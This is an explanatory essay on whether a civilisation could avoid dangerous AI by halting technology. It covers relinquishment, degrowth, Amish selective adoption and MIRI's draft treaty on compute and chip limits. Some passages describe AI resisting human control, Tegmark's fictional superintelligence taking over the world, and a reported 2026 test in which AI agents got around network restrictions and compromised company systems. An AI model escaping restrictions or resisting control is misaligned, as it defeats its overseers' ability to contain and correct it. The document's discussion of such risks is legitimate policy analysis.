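# Could a civilisation avoid dangerous AI by halting its technology?

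## What it would mean for a civilisation to stop

A deliberate halt is a civilisation's decision to stop developing some or all of its technology. Writers on AI and the long-term future discuss it as a way for a civilisation to survive, by stopping at a certain level of intelligence and technology before it builds an AI that could destroy or displace it.

The scenario has no settled name. The philosopher Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, treats it as one route to a "plateau", one of his four families of futures for humanity. The others are extinction, endlessly repeated collapse, and a "posthuman" condition in which technology has radically changed human life. He calls the decision to halt "relinquishment", which means giving up a technology, or research towards it, because people judge it too dangerous. The physicist Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, tells two stories of halted civilisations,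 "Reversion" and "1984". *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses "cultural plateau" for a future in which humanity survives because it bans research into extremely powerful AI. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, by Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), uses the looser term "status quo trajectories", which also covers a civilisation that stays recognisable for a long time without anyone having chosen that, and while its technology still advances slowly.

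Technology might also level off without any decision, because physics forbids the next step or because the next step is too hard. Cappelen and colleagues call this a "technical plateau". Bostrom finds both explanations weak. He sees no fundamental physical obstacle, and a hard step that can be broken into many feasible ones only takes longer. A real barrier would have to block every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI. Collapse differs from both a plateau and a deliberate halt because survivors can rebuild. Stable stagnation is a deliberate halt that lasts for centuries or longer, with technology neither advancing nor collapsing.

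"A certain level of intelligence" can refer to the members of the civilisation, who stop once they are clever or wise enough to see where their research leads. It can also refer to the machines, in which case the civilisation picks a level of machine intelligence and builds nothing above it. In another of Tegmark's stories, people in some zones ban any machine with general intelligence at or above the human level. Exceptional intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to agree on such a limit. But the two meanings can overlap, because some ways of raising a civilisation's own intelligence are close to AI. Bostrom discusses uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as software. An upload could copy itself in minutes or hours and think thousands of times faster than a brain, and Bostrom believes this alone could set off the runaway growth that a halt has to prevent.

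### Why anyone would want to stop

The main fear concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. How capable a system is and what goals it has are separate matters, so great ability brings no guarantee of decent aims. Tegmark repeats Bostrom's deliberately silly example of a machine whose only goal is to produce paper clips, and which kills everyone merely because it can use their atoms. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to expect conflict even with AI whose final goals have nothing to do with people. AI runs on hardware and energy, which are scarce. People will also try to control it, and a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist, since power helps with nearly everything. There may be little time to correct a mistake, either: the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at designing machines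 would design still better ones. The worst outcomes are existential risks, which Bostrom defines as the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. (The second half of that definition could also fit a civilisation that halts for ever.)

Each step of this argument is open to dispute. Bostrom himself grants that if every improvement is harder than the last, the growth in intelligence may stall. Cappelen and colleagues discuss doubts about whether intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of. They also argue that the danger may not require superintelligence, because millions of roughly human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy could be enough. If they are right, a civilisation that stops just short of superintelligence may not avoid the danger.

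### The variants, from broadest to narrowest

Reversion gives up the most technology. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, briefly describes it as a return to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish, the Christian communities in North America that refuse much modern technology. In Tegmark's full story, which is much grimmer, a company team called the Omegas has already built a superintelligent AI, Prometheus, and used it to take over the world. A propaganda campaign glorifies the farming life of 1,500 years ago. An engineered pandemic, falsely blamed on terrorists, cuts the world's population to about 100 million and leaves nobody alive who knows any science. Robots controlled by Prometheus then raze the cities, teach the survivors to farm, fish and hunt with early medieval tools, and remove what remains of modern technology, including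 power lines and paved roads. Finally, the robots dismantle one another, and a thermonuclear explosion destroys the last of them along with Prometheus.

This halts high technology for more than a thousand years. Tegmark points to a milder precedent in the Roman technologies that Europe largely forgot for about a millennium. He suggests that planners could extend the halt, for example by also erasing the knowledge of agriculture, but doubts that they could extend it indefinitely. Eventually a low-tech humanity either regains high technology or dies out, since it has no defence against the next large asteroid. The plan would therefore kill most of the people alive at the time and destroy nearly everything they had built, for a halt that is only temporary.

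In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, a global surveillance state run by humans permanently bans certain kinds of AI research. People keep much of their technology but lose their freedom. Tegmark thinks a broad relinquishment could work only this way, because if some nations give up a transformative technology and others keep it, the ones that keep it gradually become rich and strong enough to take over. His example is Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War. The Chinese had invented gunpowder but had developed firearms less aggressively than the Europeans.

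Tegmark admits that past totalitarian states mostly proved unstable, but he expects surveillance technology to change that. A former officer of the Stasi, the East German secret police, recalled being able to tap only forty phones at a time. A future world state could record every call, email and card payment on Earth and use software to pick out likely troublemakers. Tegmark's state has no dictator. People keep one another in check under rules that nobody has the power to change, and the system lasts for many millennia. Most people do not miss what superintelligence might have brought, because the state has deleted the idea from the historical record. Tegmark does not address the problem that this state polices its ban with machine learning, so it cannot ban AI outright and has to trust itself to stay well below the level it forbids to everyone else.

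In principle, a ban could exist without a world dictatorship. Cappelen and colleagues rank three possible bans by how much they forbid. The most radical would end artificial computation, for instance by outlawing programming languages, and a modern society would lose its banking, its phone networks and much of its science. A ban on machine learning, the methods by which programs improve from data, would allow ordinary software but end speech recognition and machine translation in their present form. The rationale for this ban is that the danger comes from optimisation algorithms, which are present wherever there is machine learning.

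The mildest ban in their ranking keeps existing systems and forbids more powerful ones, perhaps everything from human-level general AI upwards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, has drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence from being built. A ban of this kind requires the least sacrifice now, but it gives up whatever a superintelligence could have done for people, which Bostrom thinks includes protection against other risks. Its weakness is the boundary between permitted and forbidden systems, which Cappelen and colleagues expect to be fuzzy. It is much easier to tell whether a country still allows programming languages than whether a new model is "more powerful" in the relevant sense. One way round this is to regulate hardware. Large models need special chips that are scarce and extremely difficult to manufacture, so governments could monitor the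 chips, or forbid any chip capable of training a sufficiently powerful model.

A pause may stop exactly the same work as a permanent halt, but it is meant to end when a condition is met, usually proof that the next system would be safe. A civilisation that pauses loses time and whatever good the technology would have done in the meantime, but it does not give up the technology itself.

In Tegmark's "Gatekeeper" scenario, people build a superintelligence whose one task is to prevent the creation of another, and technological progress is, in Conn's summary, "forever stymied". The result resembles stagnation, but it falls outside the subject of this report because the civilisation has already taken the risk that a halt is meant to avoid.

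### Three conditions

A halt can prevent dangerous AI only if it begins before the dangerous system exists, covers everyone able to build one, and lasts.

Reversion, as Tegmark tells it, fails as a plan because of its timing. A superintelligence already exists when the halt begins, and the halt succeeds only because that superintelligence carries it out and then lets itself be destroyed. A real civilisation could not count on that. It could not easily know when to stop either, because the expert forecast Tegmark reports is too unstable to be a good guide. About half the AI experts at a conference in Puerto Rico guessed that human-level AI would arrive by 2055, and at a follow-up meeting two years later the date had dropped to 2047.

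For Bostrom, a decision to stop must leave no country or underground movement able to continue the research. The number of people it must cover depends on how advanced the surrounding technology is, so that number changes over time.

How long a halt must last depends on its purpose. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, so they look for an equilibrium, an arrangement that no party gains by leaving. Bostrom considers tens of thousands of years and beyond. A pause demands far less, because it needs to hold only until someone meets its condition. But it could become permanent without anyone having chosen that, if nobody can ever meet the condition, or it could merely delay dangerous AI, if governments lift it early.

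Bostrom's list of challenges overlaps with these conditions, but he starts by asking how enough unwillingness could arise to stop what looks like an inexorable process of research. When it arises matters less to him, because he wants to explain why technology might level off below the posthuman level, whereas a halt to AI that comes a year too late may be useless. He also points out that mind control or global surveillance might keep the halt in place, but might also change human life so deeply that the outcome would itself count as posthuman. This is a problem for explaining a plateau below the posthuman level, but it would not stop the halt from preventing dangerous AI. It does bear heavily on whether the result would be worth having.

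### The technological completion conjecture

Much of the doubt about halting rests on what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom's wording is safer to argue about than that of the EA Forum's reference entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, which makes the stronger claim that humanity will obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow.

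Funding decisions today affect which capabilities come sooner. Bostrom thinks that in the long run they do not affect which ones come at all, because people eventually reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding makes the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. He accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but stay out of reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued.

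The conjecture applies only if development efforts continue. After Reversion they have ceased, so the conjecture gives no reason to expect superintelligence for as long as that remains true. A civilisation that bans only superintelligence still meets the condition, because its laboratories carry on with chips, software and brain science. If the conjecture is true, superintelligence then arrives anyway. For the ban to succeed, the civilisation must be a counterexample to the conjecture, one that could build superintelligence but never does. Meanwhile, the progress it still permits keeps making superintelligence cheaper to build, so the ban has to cover more people. Halting all technology requires far greater sacrifices at the start, but it avoids this problem.

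Bostrom does allow that obtaining a capability "does not imply that the capability will be used". A civilisation might have all the knowledge and hardware needed to build a superintelligence and never build one, but it would have to keep making that choice for as long as it lasted.

A pause is compatible with the conjecture without any escape clause, because the conjecture sets no dates or order for technologies to arrive. Bostrom thinks the consequences of completed technology may depend on that order and on the laws and institutions around the technologies. Someone who fully accepts the conjecture can therefore still favour a pause, so that reliable methods of control arrive before the systems that need them.

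## The case for halting technology as a whole

Hardly anyone who argues for broad restraint wants every kind of technology to stop. Some would limit computing power, and others economic growth or several whole fields of research. They favour such broad limits mainly because they doubt that a ban on dangerous AI alone would work.

### From the Luddites to the neo-Luddites

Critics often call people who argue this way Luddites. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1817 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Nottinghamshire stocking-makers broke the wide knitting frames that employers used to make cheap stockings from cut and sewn fabric. Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, broke the shearing frames that were replacing them. Weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked steam-powered looms. Parliament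 made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812.

The Luddite stocking-makers objected to employers who cut rates, took on workers without an apprenticeship and sold shoddy goods. They often spared the knitting frames of employers who paid the agreed prices. The frame was already more than two hundred years old, and they earned their living on it, so the word "Luddite" misdescribes them when it means someone hostile to all machines.

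The neo-Luddites of the late twentieth century opposed a much wider range of technologies. In 1990 the American psychologist Chellis Glendinning, who wanted to reclaim the name, called for people to dismantle nuclear, chemical and electromagnetic technologies and genetic engineering. Even she wanted new technologies to replace them, provided they were local in scale. Neo-Luddites also tend to reverse the usual burden of proof, so that a technology stays out of use until someone shows it is safe. Most reject violence, but Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995.

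### Joy's argument for relinquishment

A passage by Kaczynski helped to start the modern debate. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, came across it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It describes a society that leaves more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Eventually people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide, even though nobody handed over power and no machine seized it. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

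Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, bases his own argument on self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ, a microscopic robot or an intelligent machine could copy itself, so one accident or attack could spread without limit. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activity. But Joy expected genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building with individual atoms and molecules) to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Companies were developing all three for profit, through small advances that each looked sensible.

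The last step in Joy's argument is that no defence would be ready in time. He concludes that people should stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and limit the "pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" behind them. He knew this was a lot to ask of a scientist. In a passage reproduced in *Suggested Solutions*, a Stanford web page on the controversy, he suggests that even open access to knowledge needs re-examining if it puts everyone in danger of extinction.

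Joy's historical evidence is the atomic bomb. Fear that Hitler would get one first drove the American project, yet the work continued after Germany's defeat, and Joy thinks momentum is the most likely reason. A plan to place nuclear work under an international agency reached the United Nations in 1946 and failed. Joy sees this history as a reason to give up a technology before anyone has built it. But it also shows governments refusing to give up a technology just after seeing what it could do.

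Joy insists that he is no Luddite, and he does not propose to stop technology in general. He thinks golden rice, a crop with added vitamin A, is probably good if developed carefully. But his three fields are so broad that giving them up would end much of modern research.

Some of his forecasts have held up better than others. He thought it quite likely that someone would invent molecular assemblers, machines that build almost anything atom by atom, by about 2020, but nobody has. He also thought computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, which no longer seems far-fetched. So far, the most capable AI has come from companies spending many billions of dollars, so his fear about small groups fits biotechnology better than AI.

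The first replies criticised Joy's proposed remedy, relinquishment. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argues that these developments are inevitable and recommends ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. More (2000), in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, calls Joy's thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. Even if both are right, Joy could still be right about the danger, since inevitable developments can be disastrous.

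In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) gives a fuller reply and accepts much of Joy's alarm. He cites Australian researchers who, while trying to make a viral contraceptive for mice, accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every mouse it infected. But he is less sure than Joy that defence is hopeless, and reports an analysis which found that runaway microscopic robots would probably starve, burn themselves up or spread slowly enough for people to respond.

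Hughes's main objection is that governments will not accept bans on technologies with good uses, and could not verify such bans if they did. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no means of investigation or enforcement, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Negotiators later tried to add spot inspections, but the United States withdrew its support in 2001, partly to protect commercial secrets. Inspecting biotechnology and nanotechnology is harder than inspecting nuclear work because the laboratories can be very small. For AI, he thinks the idea of a "facility" to inspect is irrelevant.

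Hughes would instead have a global agency monitor research, backed by sanctions and even military force. This would need more intrusive surveillance than nuclear inspection, so his doubts about verification also count against his own plan, and he concedes that it may sound as quixotic as abolition. Unlike relinquishment, however, the plan would let research on defences continue, so the world would not be unprepared if a laboratory escaped notice.

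### Why a narrow ban may have to widen

Hughes's point about verification can also support a broader halt. If inspectors cannot tell the dangerous project from thousands of harmless ones, governments could restrict something that every project needs and that is hard to hide. Bostrom's completion conjecture also supports a broader halt, since a narrowly defined technology is hard to stop while the technologies around it advance.

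One difficulty is that the same ability is often both useful and dangerous, as when an AI that can work out how to save lives can also work out how to end them. Huemer (2020) argues that the more good a technology can do, the more harm it can usually do. If he is right, no rule can remove a powerful technology's dangerous abilities and leave the rest.

A ban can also widen because its supporters realise that people could get around the first version. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose two bans on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, they suggest making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, a powerful AI chip. They also want to ban research, because AI will not always need so much computing power. By studying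 existing language models, people could learn enough about how intelligence works to need fewer chips. The restrictions then have to cover ideas as well as hardware, although they are still far narrower than a halt to all technology.

Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, would restrict computing itself by making it illegal to produce faster chips. He argues that once researchers get close to human-level AI, a small team of clever programmers anywhere could complete the work, and nobody can police every programmer. Advanced chips are easier to control because making them takes a whole industry. He compares this with the control of nuclear fuel, where making the plutonium or enriched uranium is much harder than making a bomb from it.

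He thinks the limit may already be too late, and supports this with a rough calculation. Computers of the time could understand speech almost as well as people, and he supposes the brain uses well over 0.01% of its volume for this task. A machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop computer should then be at least as powerful as a whole brain. So ideally he would also destroy existing processors and return to machines of about 10 megahertz with one megabyte of memory, roughly a desktop computer of 1990. He says these could run nearly all the most useful applications except games with elaborate graphics.

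The calculation is very crude, since it assumes that the rest of the brain's work resembles speech recognition. Berglas also underestimates what people would lose, because his examples of useful applications are mostly office software, and a return to 1990 would take away much of modern weather forecasting and genetics. However, one part of his case is stronger now. He believed that ignorance about software was holding AI back, and that slow hardware rarely was. The systems built since then depend on enormous computing power, so a limit on chips in 2008 would probably have slowed AI more than he expected.

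Berglas expects his proposal to delay disaster by only "a few decades or centuries". He would let research on safe AI continue in the meantime, so the proposal is closer to a long pause than to stable stagnation.

### Slowing growth instead

Economic growth pays for the chips and rewards the companies that use them, so some writers want to restrain growth. Supporters of degrowth want rich societies to use less energy and material and to share what they produce more equally. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, applies their view to AI through a thought experiment. He supposes that engineers can give a superintelligence any goals they choose, and that it emerges in an economy where governments hardly interfere with markets.

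He starts from the earnings that firms keep for themselves, RE, which in simplified form are:

RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

F is the value of what firms produce. From this, firms subtract wages (w) for their labour (L), payments to investors (i) and wear and tear (δ) on their capital (K), and net taxes (g). Firms that have more left over can grow faster, so over time they displace the others, whatever their managers intended.

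Advanced AI removes the technical limits on how far competition can reduce what firms pay people. Wages fall to the minimum on which people can live and work, or to nothing if machines become cheaper. Machines replace senior managers too. Firms with no human owners outcompete firms that pay dividends, so dividends also fall towards zero. The economy could go on growing, with firms selling mainly to other firms, while people starve because they cannot afford food. This can happen without any programmer giving a machine a hostile goal.

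A ban on particular features of AI would leave that competition in place. Pueyo also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out in 2015 that nuclear rules deal with objects and materials, while AI rules would have to deal with a variety of software that nobody could yet describe. Pueyo proposes changing what makes firms succeed. For example, customers and governments could favour firms that score well on a published balance sheet of their social and environmental effects. Weaker competition would also reduce the pressure to innovate, which could slow AI. He does not call for a halt, and he would let people decide democratically what level of AI is right.

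Pueyo hopes that the rich will support degrowth because they too would be harmed in his scenario. But they would first have to believe that scenario, an extreme one in which politics barely restrains markets. Profit is also only one motive for building AI. A government that fears a rival's army can spend a larger share of a smaller economy on AI, so degrowth would need international agreement, as a ban would. Pueyo does put reform of the international economy first.

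Steady-state economists, who want an economy of stable size within ecological limits, make a related argument. In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, an article for the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, Rollo calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania". He says companies are racing towards general AI largely because replacing human labour would bring enormous returns. He also mentions another writer, Michael Harvey, who hopes that resource shortages will stop the project of merging people with machines. Shortages would not be a deliberate halt, and they might not restrain AI first, because technology companies can outbid most other users of energy.

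Rollo blames growth for the danger, but he does not reject narrow bans aimed only at the most dangerous AI. He thinks AI built for single tasks, such as reading medical scans, is much safer and already very beneficial. He also notes with approval that Bloomington, Indiana, where he sits on the city council, has adopted a resolution for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence.

### How the Amish decide

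The Amish show that people can refuse useful technology for generations. About 400,000 Amish live in church districts of a few dozen families each. Each district has an *Ordnung*, a largely unwritten set of rules that members normally reaffirm twice a year before communion. A member may try a new technology while the ministers and neighbours watch how it affects family and community life. The district may then accept it, forbid it or allow it in a restricted form.

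Amish districts judge a technology by its effect on the community, much more than by its age or complexity, so their rules look inconsistent to anyone who expects a ban on modern things. Many districts forbid a telephone in the house but allow one in a shed that several families share. Members may ride in a car but not own one, since ownership would make it easy to live far apart. Some farmers use a tractor engine to drive machinery at the barn but use horses to pull machinery in the field. Many reject the public electricity grid but run tools on compressed air.

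This is selective adoption, which is very different from Tegmark's "Reversion". It works because the group is small and its members know one another. Adults choose baptism, those who then break the rules risk being shunned, and anyone can leave. A worldwide halt could not let people leave and take up the forbidden research elsewhere.

The Amish also live under the protection of a state that kept developing technology. They refuse military service and rely on other people's soldiers and police to defend them. They buy goods from modern factories and go to modern hospitals. The United States also exempts them from some of its rules. In 1972, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. If the whole world adopted the Amish way of life, nobody would be left to provide any of this.

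The Amish can watch what cars or telephones do to their neighbours before deciding whether to adopt them, but a civilisation that waits to see what superintelligence does to somebody else may wait too long. Amish restraint also hasn't made the world any safer from AI, because other people still make the chips.

### Lost defences and lost benefits

A society that halts everything could lose its defences while someone else keeps developing weapons. Hughes points out that a complete ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would also hinder research on vaccines against them, and that signatories would need those vaccines if another country cheated. Defenders of a halt can answer that cheating is difficult when the surrounding industry has also stopped. On Berglas's account of chip-making, a holdout would have to rebuild a huge industry alone. This answer works well for chips but poorly for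 germs, which people can grow in small laboratories. A broad halt also gives a successful holdout an advantage in every field.

Natural hazards threaten a halted civilisation even if nobody cheats. Hughes lists new diseases, earthquakes and asteroid impacts, and suggests that over decades it may be riskier to renounce technology than to continue. A halt at today's level would at least keep today's vaccines and telescopes, which Reversion would not. Past survival also suggests that nature is unlikely to end humanity soon. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 3,000 centuries, and if the natural risk of extinction were one in a thousand per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been only about 5%. (The inference is weaker than it looks, because only a species that survived could make it.)

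Even a small risk of extinction from natural hazards adds up if the halt never ends. If the risk is one in ten thousand per century, the chance of extinction is about 0.1% over a thousand years and 63% over a million. Natural hazards are therefore a serious objection to a permanent halt, unless the civilisation already has the defences it needs when it stops. They are only a weak objection to a pause of a century.

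The other large drawback of a halt is losing the benefits of technology other than AI. Hughes mentions cleaner energy, more food from less land and treatments for ageing that might save billions of lives this century. Joy accepts that his three fields could cure most diseases. Berglas asks in reply whether better video games are worth the annihilation of humanity, but that choice is easy only because his example is trivial. If the benefit were cancer treatment, the answer would depend on how likely the catastrophe is and how much of that risk a narrower ban would leave.

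The argument against narrow bans is that they cannot work because dangerous AI is too entangled with ordinary computing and research for anyone to separate them. But the more entangled they are, the more good a broad halt destroys. Pueyo and Rollo can reply that growth often fails to improve people's lives, so losing it matters less than economists suppose. That is most plausible for people who are already rich. A halt would keep poor countries at a lower level of technology, and Hughes records that in the talks on biological weapons, developing countries insisted on help in acquiring biotechnology for peaceful use. Advocates of degrowth answer with redistribution, which could spread existing medicines much more fairly but could not supply a cure that nobody has discovered.

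## The case for halting only advanced AI

Supporters of a narrower halt think people can separate dangerous AI from the rest of technology. Their main reason is that the chips such AI needs are scarce enough for governments to control.

### What would stop and what would go on

Yudkowsky and Soares are not hostile to technology in general, and in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they complain that the United States regulates far too much. They think slow approval of new medicines kills more people than it saves, and that heavy rules nearly destroyed the American nuclear power industry. Every state requires an exam for hairdressers. They take this as proof that governments can hold a technology back, and think it would be absurd to do so with housing and medicine but not with superintelligence.

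These examples show that a government can slow one industry while the rest of the economy carries on, but not that governments can stop an industry everywhere. Licensing rules for hairdressers can work at home even if nobody follows them abroad. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, so their ban would have to succeed far more completely than the rules they cite.

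Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most people would barely notice a halt to advanced AI, since hardly anyone keeps dozens of top-end AI chips at home. People could keep using existing chatbots, and work on self-driving cars could continue. They would also allow medical AI under supervision, provided it avoids "dangerous generality". People would miss out on systems that are better than today's but not lethal. For anyone worried about lost progress, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend speeding up other fields, for example by building nuclear power plants or letting biochemists try to make people healthier and smarter.

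Halting only advanced AI would leave in use whatever systems exist when the halt begins, which is reasonable only if those systems are safe enough. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reports in *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* that in July 2026, AI agents in an internal test got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of two AI companies, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

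In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) draws the line at AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as having all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. He would not build AGI, but he would keep developing "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it lacks the full combination. A superhuman chess program, for instance, is intelligent without being general.

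In one sense, not building AGI is easy, because building it takes an enormous, deliberate effort. Aguirre compares the money and people now devoted to AI with a dozen Manhattan Projects, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The work also needs specialised chips that only a handful of companies make, so governments can enforce limits through those companies. Aguirre proposes that governments measure all the computation used for large AI systems and cap it for both training and running them. The cap on running would stop AI from operating too quickly. Security features in the chips, like those in modern phones, would help enforce the caps.

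A cap on computation limits some of Aguirre's three properties better than others. Engineers can make a general model more autonomous by adding software around it, without another huge training run. Aguirre partly addresses this by proposing that developers be strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties, while those who build more limited systems are protected. Liability would deter a careful company more than a government that wants a military advantage.

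### Limits on training and on chips

The most detailed plan for a narrow halt is the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) gives the full text and the reasons for each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work.

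Scher and colleagues want a global agreement because they think a smaller one would soon fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries, with no means of stopping anyone else, would probably gain a couple of years.

The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs.

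| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the computation used in training instead. They set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best when they wrote, used about three times the permitted amount. The limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could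 not recall those copies, but they could limit how much people improved them.

Inspectors cannot enforce these limits unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, countries would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years for 10²⁴, which a data centre with 100,000 of them could perform in under three hours.

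Very large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so satellites can spot a big site's power lines and waste heat. Groups of fewer than 100 chips are much harder to find, so investigators would rely on sales records, informers and payments to owners who come forward. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They insist on tracing old chips as well as new ones because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's total.

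New chips are easier to follow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared facility. A factory that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so a data centre with slow cables between its chips could serve users but not train a large model. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work that operators declared. If they still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

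It is much harder to check that nobody is using a finished model for something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues could largely set that problem aside because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to advance such research much. If models can do this by the time a halt begins, governments will have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. Scher and colleagues give this as one of their main reasons for not delaying a halt.

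They also considered destroying the chips. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give others time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people can continue to use existing AI, and accept that a country that cheats could move faster.

### Policing research

The draft also restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips. Once the technical body classed a line of research as prohibited, countries could not fund it, teach it or allow anyone to publish it. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, could continue.

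The limits on research are the hardest part of the design to defend. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't detect a new idea, which could occur to anyone. The limits would also extend a treaty about data centres to what people may teach and publish.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think the halt would fail without such restrictions. As Yudkowsky and Soares also warn, research lets people build the same AI with fewer chips. The computation needed has been falling about threefold a year. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved as much computation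 as two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need few chips from the start.

Some proponents of a halt think it could be enforced because few people develop advanced AI. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Most researchers want legal, paid jobs, so cutting funding and banning publication would by themselves have a large effect. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent for restricting publication. Under it, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out. Whether that rule is constitutional remains unsettled.

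The reply explains well why limits on training need limits on research, but it is less convincing about whether the limits would work. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI unnoticed, and limits on chips would not prevent that either. The research limits would also cover some safety research, which the halt is supposed to allow time for, because learning how a model works can help people build a stronger one. Somebody would have to decide which safety findings are too dangerous to publish. Governments could abuse such powers, but Scher and colleagues think an unrestrained race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny.

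### Cheats and holdouts

Under the draft, countries would check compliance by watching one another with their own satellites and spies, and would promise not to interfere with one another's monitoring. They would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. If there was credible evidence of cheating, inspectors could demand access to a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

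However, every member of the Executive Council must approve such an inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other country could still act on its own intelligence, but it would be accusing a nuclear power without the inspection that might have settled whether the accusation was true.

Countries that refuse to join could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, coalition members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. They could then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb particular facilities. A member that attacked would have to announce its purpose and stop once the threat was gone, and other members would agree not to retaliate. A member could withdraw after a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Abecassis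 compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals who face an urgent common threat.

Scher and colleagues think these powers are necessary because a single failure would defeat the agreement. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, on which they model parts of their draft, has lasted even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing it and North Korea withdrew from it. The main precedents they give for military action are strikes on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. An attack on a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, and that country's leaders would know how reluctant other countries were to risk one.

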